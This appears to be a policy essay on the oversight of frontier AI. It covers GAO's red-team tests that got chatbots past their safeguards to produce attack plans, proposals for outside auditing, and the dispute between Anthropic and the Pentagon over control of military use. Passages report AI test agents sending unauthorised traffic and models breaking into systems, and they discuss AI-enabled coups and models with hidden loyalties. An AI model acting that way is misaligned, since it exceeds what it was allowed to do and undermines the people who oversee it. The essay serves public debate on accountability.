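Anthropic made the best methodological objection, which was that GAO had not measured what an investigator could have found without AI and so could not show how much the chatbots had added. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. It also accepted Anthropic's points that the tests captured a single moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not show which chatbot was safest. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. It asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

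OpenAI objected that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added from other sources. The company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and reran the requests behind them on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. OpenAI found that three of the original responses fell short of its policies and said Astra refused the requests that had led to them (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026)). Nobody outside the company has verified this. Rerunning old requests is also an easier test for a model than facing a person who can change tactics after a refusal.

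Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that Google's safeguards had since improved. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said much the same and added that the paid American accounts GAO had used carried a lower risk than free or foreign ones and faced different moderation. The point about accounts is not very reassuring, because someone planning an attack in the United States could also pay for one.

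GAO's results disprove only a claim that the safeguards always work, which the companies had mostly avoided making. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. Even so, on every product it tested, GAO got past all the layers of protection between its investigators and an answer. The lack of a comparison with ordinary research matters a lot for judging how dangerous the answers were, but less for judging whether the safeguards worked as designed.

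Kevin Walsh of GAO said the report made no recommendations because it was about private companies, not government agencies. GAO can't order a developer to fix anything, but its report will reach Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January. She told reporters that one of its first hearings would be about AI risks, according to WHDH's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The companies have already answered GAO in writing, but her committee could question them about their answers.

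### Proposals for supervised self-regulation

METR has deep access, but at a time and on terms that suit the developer. GAO could choose when to check, but it saw only what a paying customer sees. Several proposals try to make outside checks both thorough and hard to refuse without creating a large new regulator. They generally have private experts do the checking under government supervision.

#### A standards body like FINRA

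Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit, funded by member fees, that regulates American stockbrokers. A brokerage generally has to join before it can sell shares to the public. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms with its own staff, and can fine, suspend or expel firms that break the rules. The SEC, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

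An AI body built this way would have a significant advantage over the White House accord because a developer could not choose or dismiss its inspectors. The body could also pay salaries closer to the industry's and change its rules more quickly than a government agency can.

But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. A frontier AI body might have six members, each supplying a large share of the budget and much of the expertise, and its rules could easily end up describing what those six already do. FINRA has also had failures. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had held senior posts at its predecessor, and years of inspections of his brokerage did not uncover the fraud.

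The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion without that review was probably unconstitutional. A private body that could take a developer's AI models off the market would need a government agency with enough staff to review its decisions promptly.

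#### Certifiers licensed by the government

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a certification scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private organisations to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to seek certification, and those that earned it would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

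California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan. In its original form, the state's attorney general would have licensed the certifiers, and a certified developer would have had a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill became law that year.

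Ball's scheme gives developers a strong reason to volunteer. A company that lost its certificate would also lose its legal protection and could face very expensive lawsuits. A bad report under the White House accord has no such consequence.

The weakness is that certifiers would compete for business from the developers they certify. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies took fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave many bad securities their highest grade. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a careless certifier's licence, which should make developers wary of the most lenient one. For this to work, officials would have to spot carelessness before a disaster exposed it.

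The legal protection also weakens the position of people who are harmed. Under a rule like the original SB 813, a bereaved family suing over a chatbot's advice might first have to overcome the protection given by the developer's certificate, even though they had no part in choosing the organisation that issued it.

#### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper published in January by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many colleagues, addresses a different weakness of audits. Two companies can both say an outsider has audited them, even if one opened its records for months and the other allowed only a few days of tests. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a developer's claims,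 using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The scale would make the promise in the White House accord much easier to judge. If companies named their auditors and the level of each audit, others could compare their claims. METR's position at Anthropic is hard to place on such a scale. METR has continuous access, but it can't see customer data or the models' architecture, and it relies on employees being candid.

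An audit's level reflects how thorough it was, so a company audited at a high level could still have poor safeguards. The levels themselves impose no penalty for that. Customers, insurers or regulators would have to decide not to deal with a company that had a bad report or an audit at too low a level.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the auditor | What follows a failed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
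| White House accord | Presumably the developer | The developer | Its board committee has to ensure that the company fixes the problem |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's own funders; Anthropic provides offices and equipment | Anthropic | METR can publish its findings |
| A body like FINRA | Developers, through membership fees | The body, which uses its own inspectors | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with an appeal to a government agency |
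| Ball's licensed certifiers | Presumably developers, through fees | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | Loss of the certificate and of the legal protection |
| Assurance levels | Depends on who requires the audit | Depends on who requires the audit | Nothing automatic; customers, insurers or regulators would have to react |

An inspector is best protected when the company can't replace them, and of the arrangements in the table, only a body like FINRA would offer that protection. Who pays for the inspection matters less. FINRA's members pay for their own inspections but can't switch to another inspector without leaving the business. Anthropic still decides whether METR's staff can come in, even though it doesn't fund METR.

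#### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could settle some of these questions through the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would override state rules on subjects including third-party auditing. The version introduced in July could override measures such as the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315, but states could keep such measures under the revision Lori Trahan outlined in November.

The revised text is not yet public, so it is unclear who would choose the auditors or what they could do about a bad result. Congress had not passed either version by the end of November. Any bill that has not become law lapses when the new Congress convenes in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

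## The arguments over whether developers or states should have the final say

At present, if an outside auditor reports that a safeguard doesn't work, the developer usually still decides whether to release the model. The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 started a public argument over whether developers should have that decision. The participants often argue about different things, because "the final say" can mean deciding whether a model is released, who may use it, or what they may use it for. A person can consistently want governments to decide one of these and developers another.

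### The case for elected governments

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, argued that decisions about military force belong to the public, which makes them through officials it can vote out. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so in Luckey's view Anthropic takes a decision away from them if it limits what the Pentagon may do with Claude. Fortune (2026) quotes him as warning of a "corporatocracy" in which executives control foreign policy. He also thought that no limit is as simple as it looks. In a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he asked whether parking an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast counts as defensive. He wanted elected officials to answer such questions.

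In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, sets out the Pentagon's reasoning more fully. Fried adds that if every supplier set its own limits, an operation could satisfy one supplier's policy and break another's. As the military comes to depend on AI, the power to withhold it also gives suppliers leverage over the state. Fried does not conclude that governments should have unlimited discretion, and part of the worry is weaker given Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic could not switch off a model already running on the Pentagon's systems.

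The most serious objection is that Luckey's premises support elected lawmaking, whereas Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was demanding a contract term, "all lawful uses", that Congress had not told AI companies to accept. Luckey could rightly reply that Hegseth answers to an elected president and that Congress can't write every contract, but that justifies the department in choosing another supplier, a switch Anthropic had offered to help with. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) also reports a remark that weakens his case: he said that somebody could probably have got equivalent policies by asking more tactfully. If so, the limits themselves can't have been an intolerable threat to democracy.

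Voters in one country also can't authorise decisions for everyone. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, Europeans lost it too, and a French government advisory council called this "the materialization of the kill switch", as Fried recounts. Germans who lost access had no vote in the American election. Germany can regulate AI within its borders, as defenders of state authority can point out, but it can't make an American company keep a service running against American orders. In practice, then, "elected governments" often means the government of the country where the developer is based.

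Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, agreed with Luckey but made an argument he called "much more basic and brutal". Amodei has predicted that AI will become extraordinarily powerful and has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasoned that if Amodei is right, an AI company could one day rival the American military, and no government tolerates such an independent power. He concluded that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will either destroy it or remove Amodei.

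Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has spent years calling for government oversight of AI, replied that Thompson had slipped from predicting what powerful states do to saying that everyone should accept it. He also doubted that fear of private superweapons explained the Pentagon's behaviour, since a government with that fear would presumably regulate the whole industry and propose legislation rather than single out the company that had worked with it most closely. The first objection still holds. The second is weaker now, because by the summer the administration was asking several developers to show it their models before release, but it remains a good point about the February dispute, when Hegseth's complaint was about a contract.

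OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly sided with the government. When he made a deal with the Pentagon, he announced the same two red lines as Anthropic but let the Pentagon define surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* (2026). He reasoned that an elected government, not a private company, should define ethical use. He also wrote that it might be better if artificial general intelligence were a government project, as David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute notes in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*.

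OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal law published that June, would give governments less power than its opening pages suggest. It states that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms", and proposes that the government's testing centre, CAISI, eventually evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not "approve or block deployments", and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The government would write the rules, but the developer would still have the final say on each model. In American aviation, by contrast, a manufacturer can't put a new airliner into passenger service until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies it. OpenAI's best defence is that CAISI isn't ready for that responsibility, and the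 plan does leave room for CAISI to take on new duties later.

Wroe thinks a state has a legitimacy that a company lacks, because a democratic state exists to serve all its people and answers to them. But he doubts that the Pentagon's approach, which he sums up as "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it", will work for long. He argues that as AI spreads through civil life, governments will have to do more than buy it and occasionally regulate it.

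### The case for developers

Defenders of developers usually make narrow claims about what developers know, what they may refuse to do, and what a government might do without them. Few people argue that developers should govern everyone.

The argument from expertise is that the developer runs the tests and sees new abilities first, so it can stop a dangerous model before anyone outside knows about it. Amodei's statement that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons is an example of this argument. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), written before most of today's regulation existed, also expected regulators to know much less than the companies.

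Developers' greater knowledge is a good reason for officials to listen to them, but not obviously a reason to obey them. Amodei could have explained the risk to Hegseth and left the decision to him. A defender of giving developers the final say might answer that an official without his own experts can't tell sound advice from a sales pitch and may ignore an inconvenient warning.

The incidents of 2026 also suggest that developers know less about their systems than they would have to for the argument to hold. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*, drawing on a report by a UN scientific panel, that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from test agents in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic found break-ins by its models only when it searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure.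 Both companies still knew more than anyone else, but mainly because they had the records, which a law could make available to inspectors.

The argument that developers may refuse government work doesn't depend on expertise. In a free country people may decline to work on what they think is wrong, and the government shouldn't punish them for it. Wiblin answered Luckey's appeal to democracy by pointing out that undemocratic countries are the ones where people can't refuse the state's offers. Dean Ball, the policy researcher who proposed licensed certifiers, said that threatening Anthropic's existence over a contract dispute was "not how America should work" (TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026)). Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, but that is no reason to discount his defense of Anthropic, because the two companies are competitors.

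A developer's refusal carries less power when the buyer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon could. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered its models within hours and that the department had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's limits were therefore not much of a veto. Wroe worries about a future in which AI improves itself and one company turns a small lead into an insurmountable one. If that company refused to sell, it would be deciding for the whole country, and Luckey's objection would be much stronger. The right to refuse would then need a limit, which Congress could set openly instead of leaving it to a defence secretary.

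#### The developer as a check on the state

The most ambitious argument is that a developer can restrain a government that would misuse AI. Governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could remove that restraint by replacing them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, including soldiers and police (Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*). His figure is a guess, but the argument would hold even if AI replaced only the analysts who now have to read what a surveillance programme collects.

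Existing law might not restrain the government enough. Amodei noted that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* expresses doubt that the department would obey even current law, so a promise to stick to "all legal uses" would offer little protection. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome a supplier's limits because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

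But nobody elected the developer to do this, and nobody can make it continue. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when keeping it became a disadvantage, and it could drop its limits on surveillance too. A developer could also misuse its own AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, warns that the head of a government or of an AI company could use AI to seize power, because AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup has always needed. The danger grows if AI systems are loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, or if only a few people have access to the most capable ones. The paper recommends rules against models helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems. A developer's limit on military use gives some protection against a coup by a head of government, but none against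 one by the company's own leaders.

Thompson is also uneasy about surveillance, but he wants new laws and stronger oversight to deal with it. Amodei had said the law had not yet caught up with AI. They differ mainly over what to do until it does. Thompson would leave the decision to elected officials under current law, while Amodei would withhold the product.

### Dividing the decision

Several writers reject the choice between developer and state. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026), whose author works for the Canadian company Ond Holdings, divides authority by type of decision. Wang accepts that a developer may deserve an emergency veto over releasing a catastrophic model, because the developer sees the danger first, but argues that once a bank or hospital uses the model, that organisation should decide what the model may do there. If an AI agent is about to change a bank's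 payment system, the developer sees only a command, while the bank knows whether the system is critical, who has to approve the change, and whether the change is reversible.

Wang scores developers and users of AI on six criteria, and developers score higher only on seeing new risks early. The scoring favours his conclusion somewhat. One criterion is avoiding concentration of power, which a few large developers can hardly satisfy, and he recommends a control system that he proposed in earlier work. His examples from ordinary business are still convincing.

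Wang's principle is harder to apply to public dangers. He wants whoever bears the consequences to make the decision, and he assumes this is usually the organisation using the model. In the Pentagon dispute that organisation was the Pentagon, so his principle would seem to favour Hegseth. But the people under surveillance would bear the consequences of mass surveillance. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI was both developer and user, while the consequences fell on an Australian agency that had not agreed to anything.

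Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can stop a decision. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time, with something to lose if they don't. They argue that building, checking and stopping are now done by different people. Companies build and decide, while outside evaluators can usually warn but can't stop anything. They want every developer to say publicly who inside the company can say no, who outside it checks the decision and with what power, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A proper answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop the work that someone has used or tested.

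OpenAI could answer some of this for GPT-6 Astra. Its framework gives the decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, and the August pause showed that the company could stop. It would have more trouble with the outside check, since none of the organisations that tested the model had any power over its release. The Commerce Department is an important exception to the paper's account of outsiders because it did stop Anthropic's models in June, but it acted without a published standard for when to use that power.

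For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish their answers, which any company could do without waiting for its rivals. They accept that publication doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release, and say that contracts and laws should follow. But they expect that once the answers are published, nobody could claim after a disaster not to have known who was responsible.

In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board argues that companies drop their rules when it suits them, and that governments regulate when it suits them and sometimes end up censoring. The article therefore proposes a "third way," in which oversight boards, watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users act together as a counterweight to both. But these groups would need power, and they would have to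 get it from a company or a state. A company can agree by contract to obey a board, but someone still has to enforce the contract.

Courts already have that kind of power. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that people harmed by a careless developer can sue, and that an industry would find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. But courts act after the harm and often take years. A company also can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages is a much weaker deterrent against the largest disasters. The three researchers would choose regulation if they had to pick one, with lawsuits in support.

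A government could also build its own AI. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) proposes an "AI Public Option", meaning models that public institutions develop and run under democratic control. Private companies would keep selling their models but would have to match the public standard to win business. Users could more easily leave a company whose rules they dislike. However, building frontier models would be expensive, and the government would have a capable model with no outside developer to object to its use.

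### Nuclear weapons, credit ratings and Meta's Oversight Board

Thompson's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons is the strongest argument for state control, and Anthropic helped popularize it. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) observes that Anthropic had argued for treating powerful AI as a technology whose spread governments must prevent, and that the government then used the same logic against the company.

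The nuclear comparison fits the supply of AI hardware quite well. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control had between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain had between one and three. Training a frontier model also requires huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore watch AI development somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear material. Belfield suggested that governments might eventually approve training runs in advance and refuse advanced chips to countries that wouldn't accept inspection.

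The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once training is over, because people can copy a finished model but not plutonium. Fried cites a report that at least seven Chinese developers make capable systems that anyone can download. Belfield acknowledged that his proposals would make much less sense if better methods reduced the computing power that developers need. Nuclear weapons also have no everyday use, so the American government could keep them to itself without taking over much of the economy. It never had to take them from a private owner because it built the first ones. Civil nuclear power is a closer match, because private companies in the United States have run reactors under government licence since the 1950s.

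Credit-rating agencies are private companies whose judgements gained legal force. From the 1970s, American financial rules relied on the ratings of approved agencies, so a good rating worked partly as official permission to hold a bond. When investors sued over bad ratings, the agencies argued that the ratings were only opinions. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Like the rating agencies, OpenAI presented its judgement as an opinion when it said it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and California's SB 53 gives legal force to frameworks that developers write themselves.

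A developer's conflict of interest is more direct than a rating agency's, because the developer judges its own product and the agency judges a client's. Ratings are also easier to check against results. There are thousands of bonds, and some default over the years, so investors can see whether the top-rated bonds were as safe as their grades implied. A developer releases only a few frontier models a year, and if one has not yet contributed to a catastrophe, the model may have been safe or the developer may just have been lucky.

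Meta's Oversight Board comes closest to an independent court inside a technology company. Its 21 members review Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms, and their rulings on individual cases bind the company. In one case, Meta restored a Taiwanese government video warning about scams after the Board overturned its decision to remove it. AI developers could set up a similar independent panel for people who lose their accounts or are refused access to restricted functions, such as a security researcher whose application was rejected.

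A body like Meta's Oversight Board would work less well for AI releases, because Meta can restore a video but a developer can't undo what people have already done with a dangerous model. The Board's wider recommendations don't bind Meta, and the founding member publicly criticised the company's retreat from content moderation but couldn't prevent it. Meta chose many of the first members, although the Board now recruits its own, and Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board. The founding member wants any similar body for AI to have broader funding and the power to act before harm occurs.

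### Whether developers want regulation for their own benefit

Critics suspect that developers ask for regulation to gain an advantage. Thompson accuses Amodei of opposing open models because he wants to be the only winner. Schneier on Security calls Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon "primarily posturing" and suggests that the good publicity could be worth more than the lost contracts. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah conceded at the Vatican in May that developers can't set the ethical limits of AI alone, because competition and money shape what they build.

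The publicity theory is hard to test. Anthropic told a court that the Pentagon's full set of restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, which would be a large loss to risk for publicity. But investors kept putting very large sums into the company after the dispute. Both facts are compatible with a sincere refusal that also turned out to be good for business.

A developer's proposals are better evidence, because they show whether it would accept burdensome rules. In its plan, OpenAI accepts yearly outside audits, compulsory testing and enforceable penalties, and rejects blanket protection from liability. But the plan would also override state laws on frontier safety, including those of California and New York, which were among the strictest in the country. It would leave the release decision with OpenAI, and it would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not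 been through a recognised safety evaluation, which might favour companies with the money and staff to complete one.

The plan's testing requirement covers only the most capable models, so the usual suspicion that big companies want rules small rivals can't afford applies less well here. The charge of self-interest is more convincing against the plan's limits on government power. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and a single national standard has advantages for everyone, but legislators have reason to look most closely at the clauses that protect the company proposing them.

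### What the public wants

During the Pentagon dispute, YouGov polled Americans for The Economist on whether AI companies should limit what the military does with their products. According to Wiblin, almost twice as many people supported such limits as wanted the military to be unrestricted. The result is awkward for Luckey, who argued in the name of the people. He could fairly reply that democracies decide through elections, not polls. The poll also doesn't show that Americans want companies to have the final say in general. Some respondents may have agreed with Anthropic about surveillance and weapons, and might have answered differently about a company that wanted fewer limits than the government did.

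In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and about as many had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. The survey predates the break-ins and government orders of 2026, which could have moved opinion in either direction. If the result still holds, it fits proposals to divide authority better than proposals to give either companies or the government the final say.

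### Which conduct is quasi-governmental

Whether developers are quasi-governmental depends on what they are doing. The three tests are whether a company governs outsiders, whether the law treats its actions as the government's, and whether the people affected can leave or appeal.

| What the developer does | Does it govern outsiders? | Is it legally the government's act? | Can people leave or appeal? |
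|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a safety framework or pauses its own training | Mostly no; the rules are for its own staff | No | People at risk from the model can do neither |
| Suspends an ordinary customer | Yes | No | They can usually switch to a rival |
| Decides who gets a model's strongest cyber functions | Yes, much like a licensing office | Not normally | Difficult if no rival has an equal model; no independent appeal |
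| Limits military use in a contract | Barely; the buyer can refuse the terms | No | Yes; the Pentagon could turn to a rival |
| Cuts off users on a government order | Yes, but under the government's rule | Possibly | They can sue the government |
| Loses control of an agent that breaks into a website | No; this is harm, not rule-making | No | The website's owner can do neither |

The label fits best when a developer controls access to dangerous abilities, because someone the developer rejects may have no comparable alternative. People used it most in the Pentagon dispute, where it fits badly because Anthropic was setting terms for one very powerful customer that was free to buy from a rival.

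Legal status matters most when developers and governments act together. In June, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for organisations on a government list, and OpenAI shared the names of its first GPT-5.6 partners with officials. A person excluded because officials required it might have been able to raise constitutional objections, but these would probably fail if the company had chosen freely. Developers and officials can therefore both benefit from leaving it unclear who made the choice.
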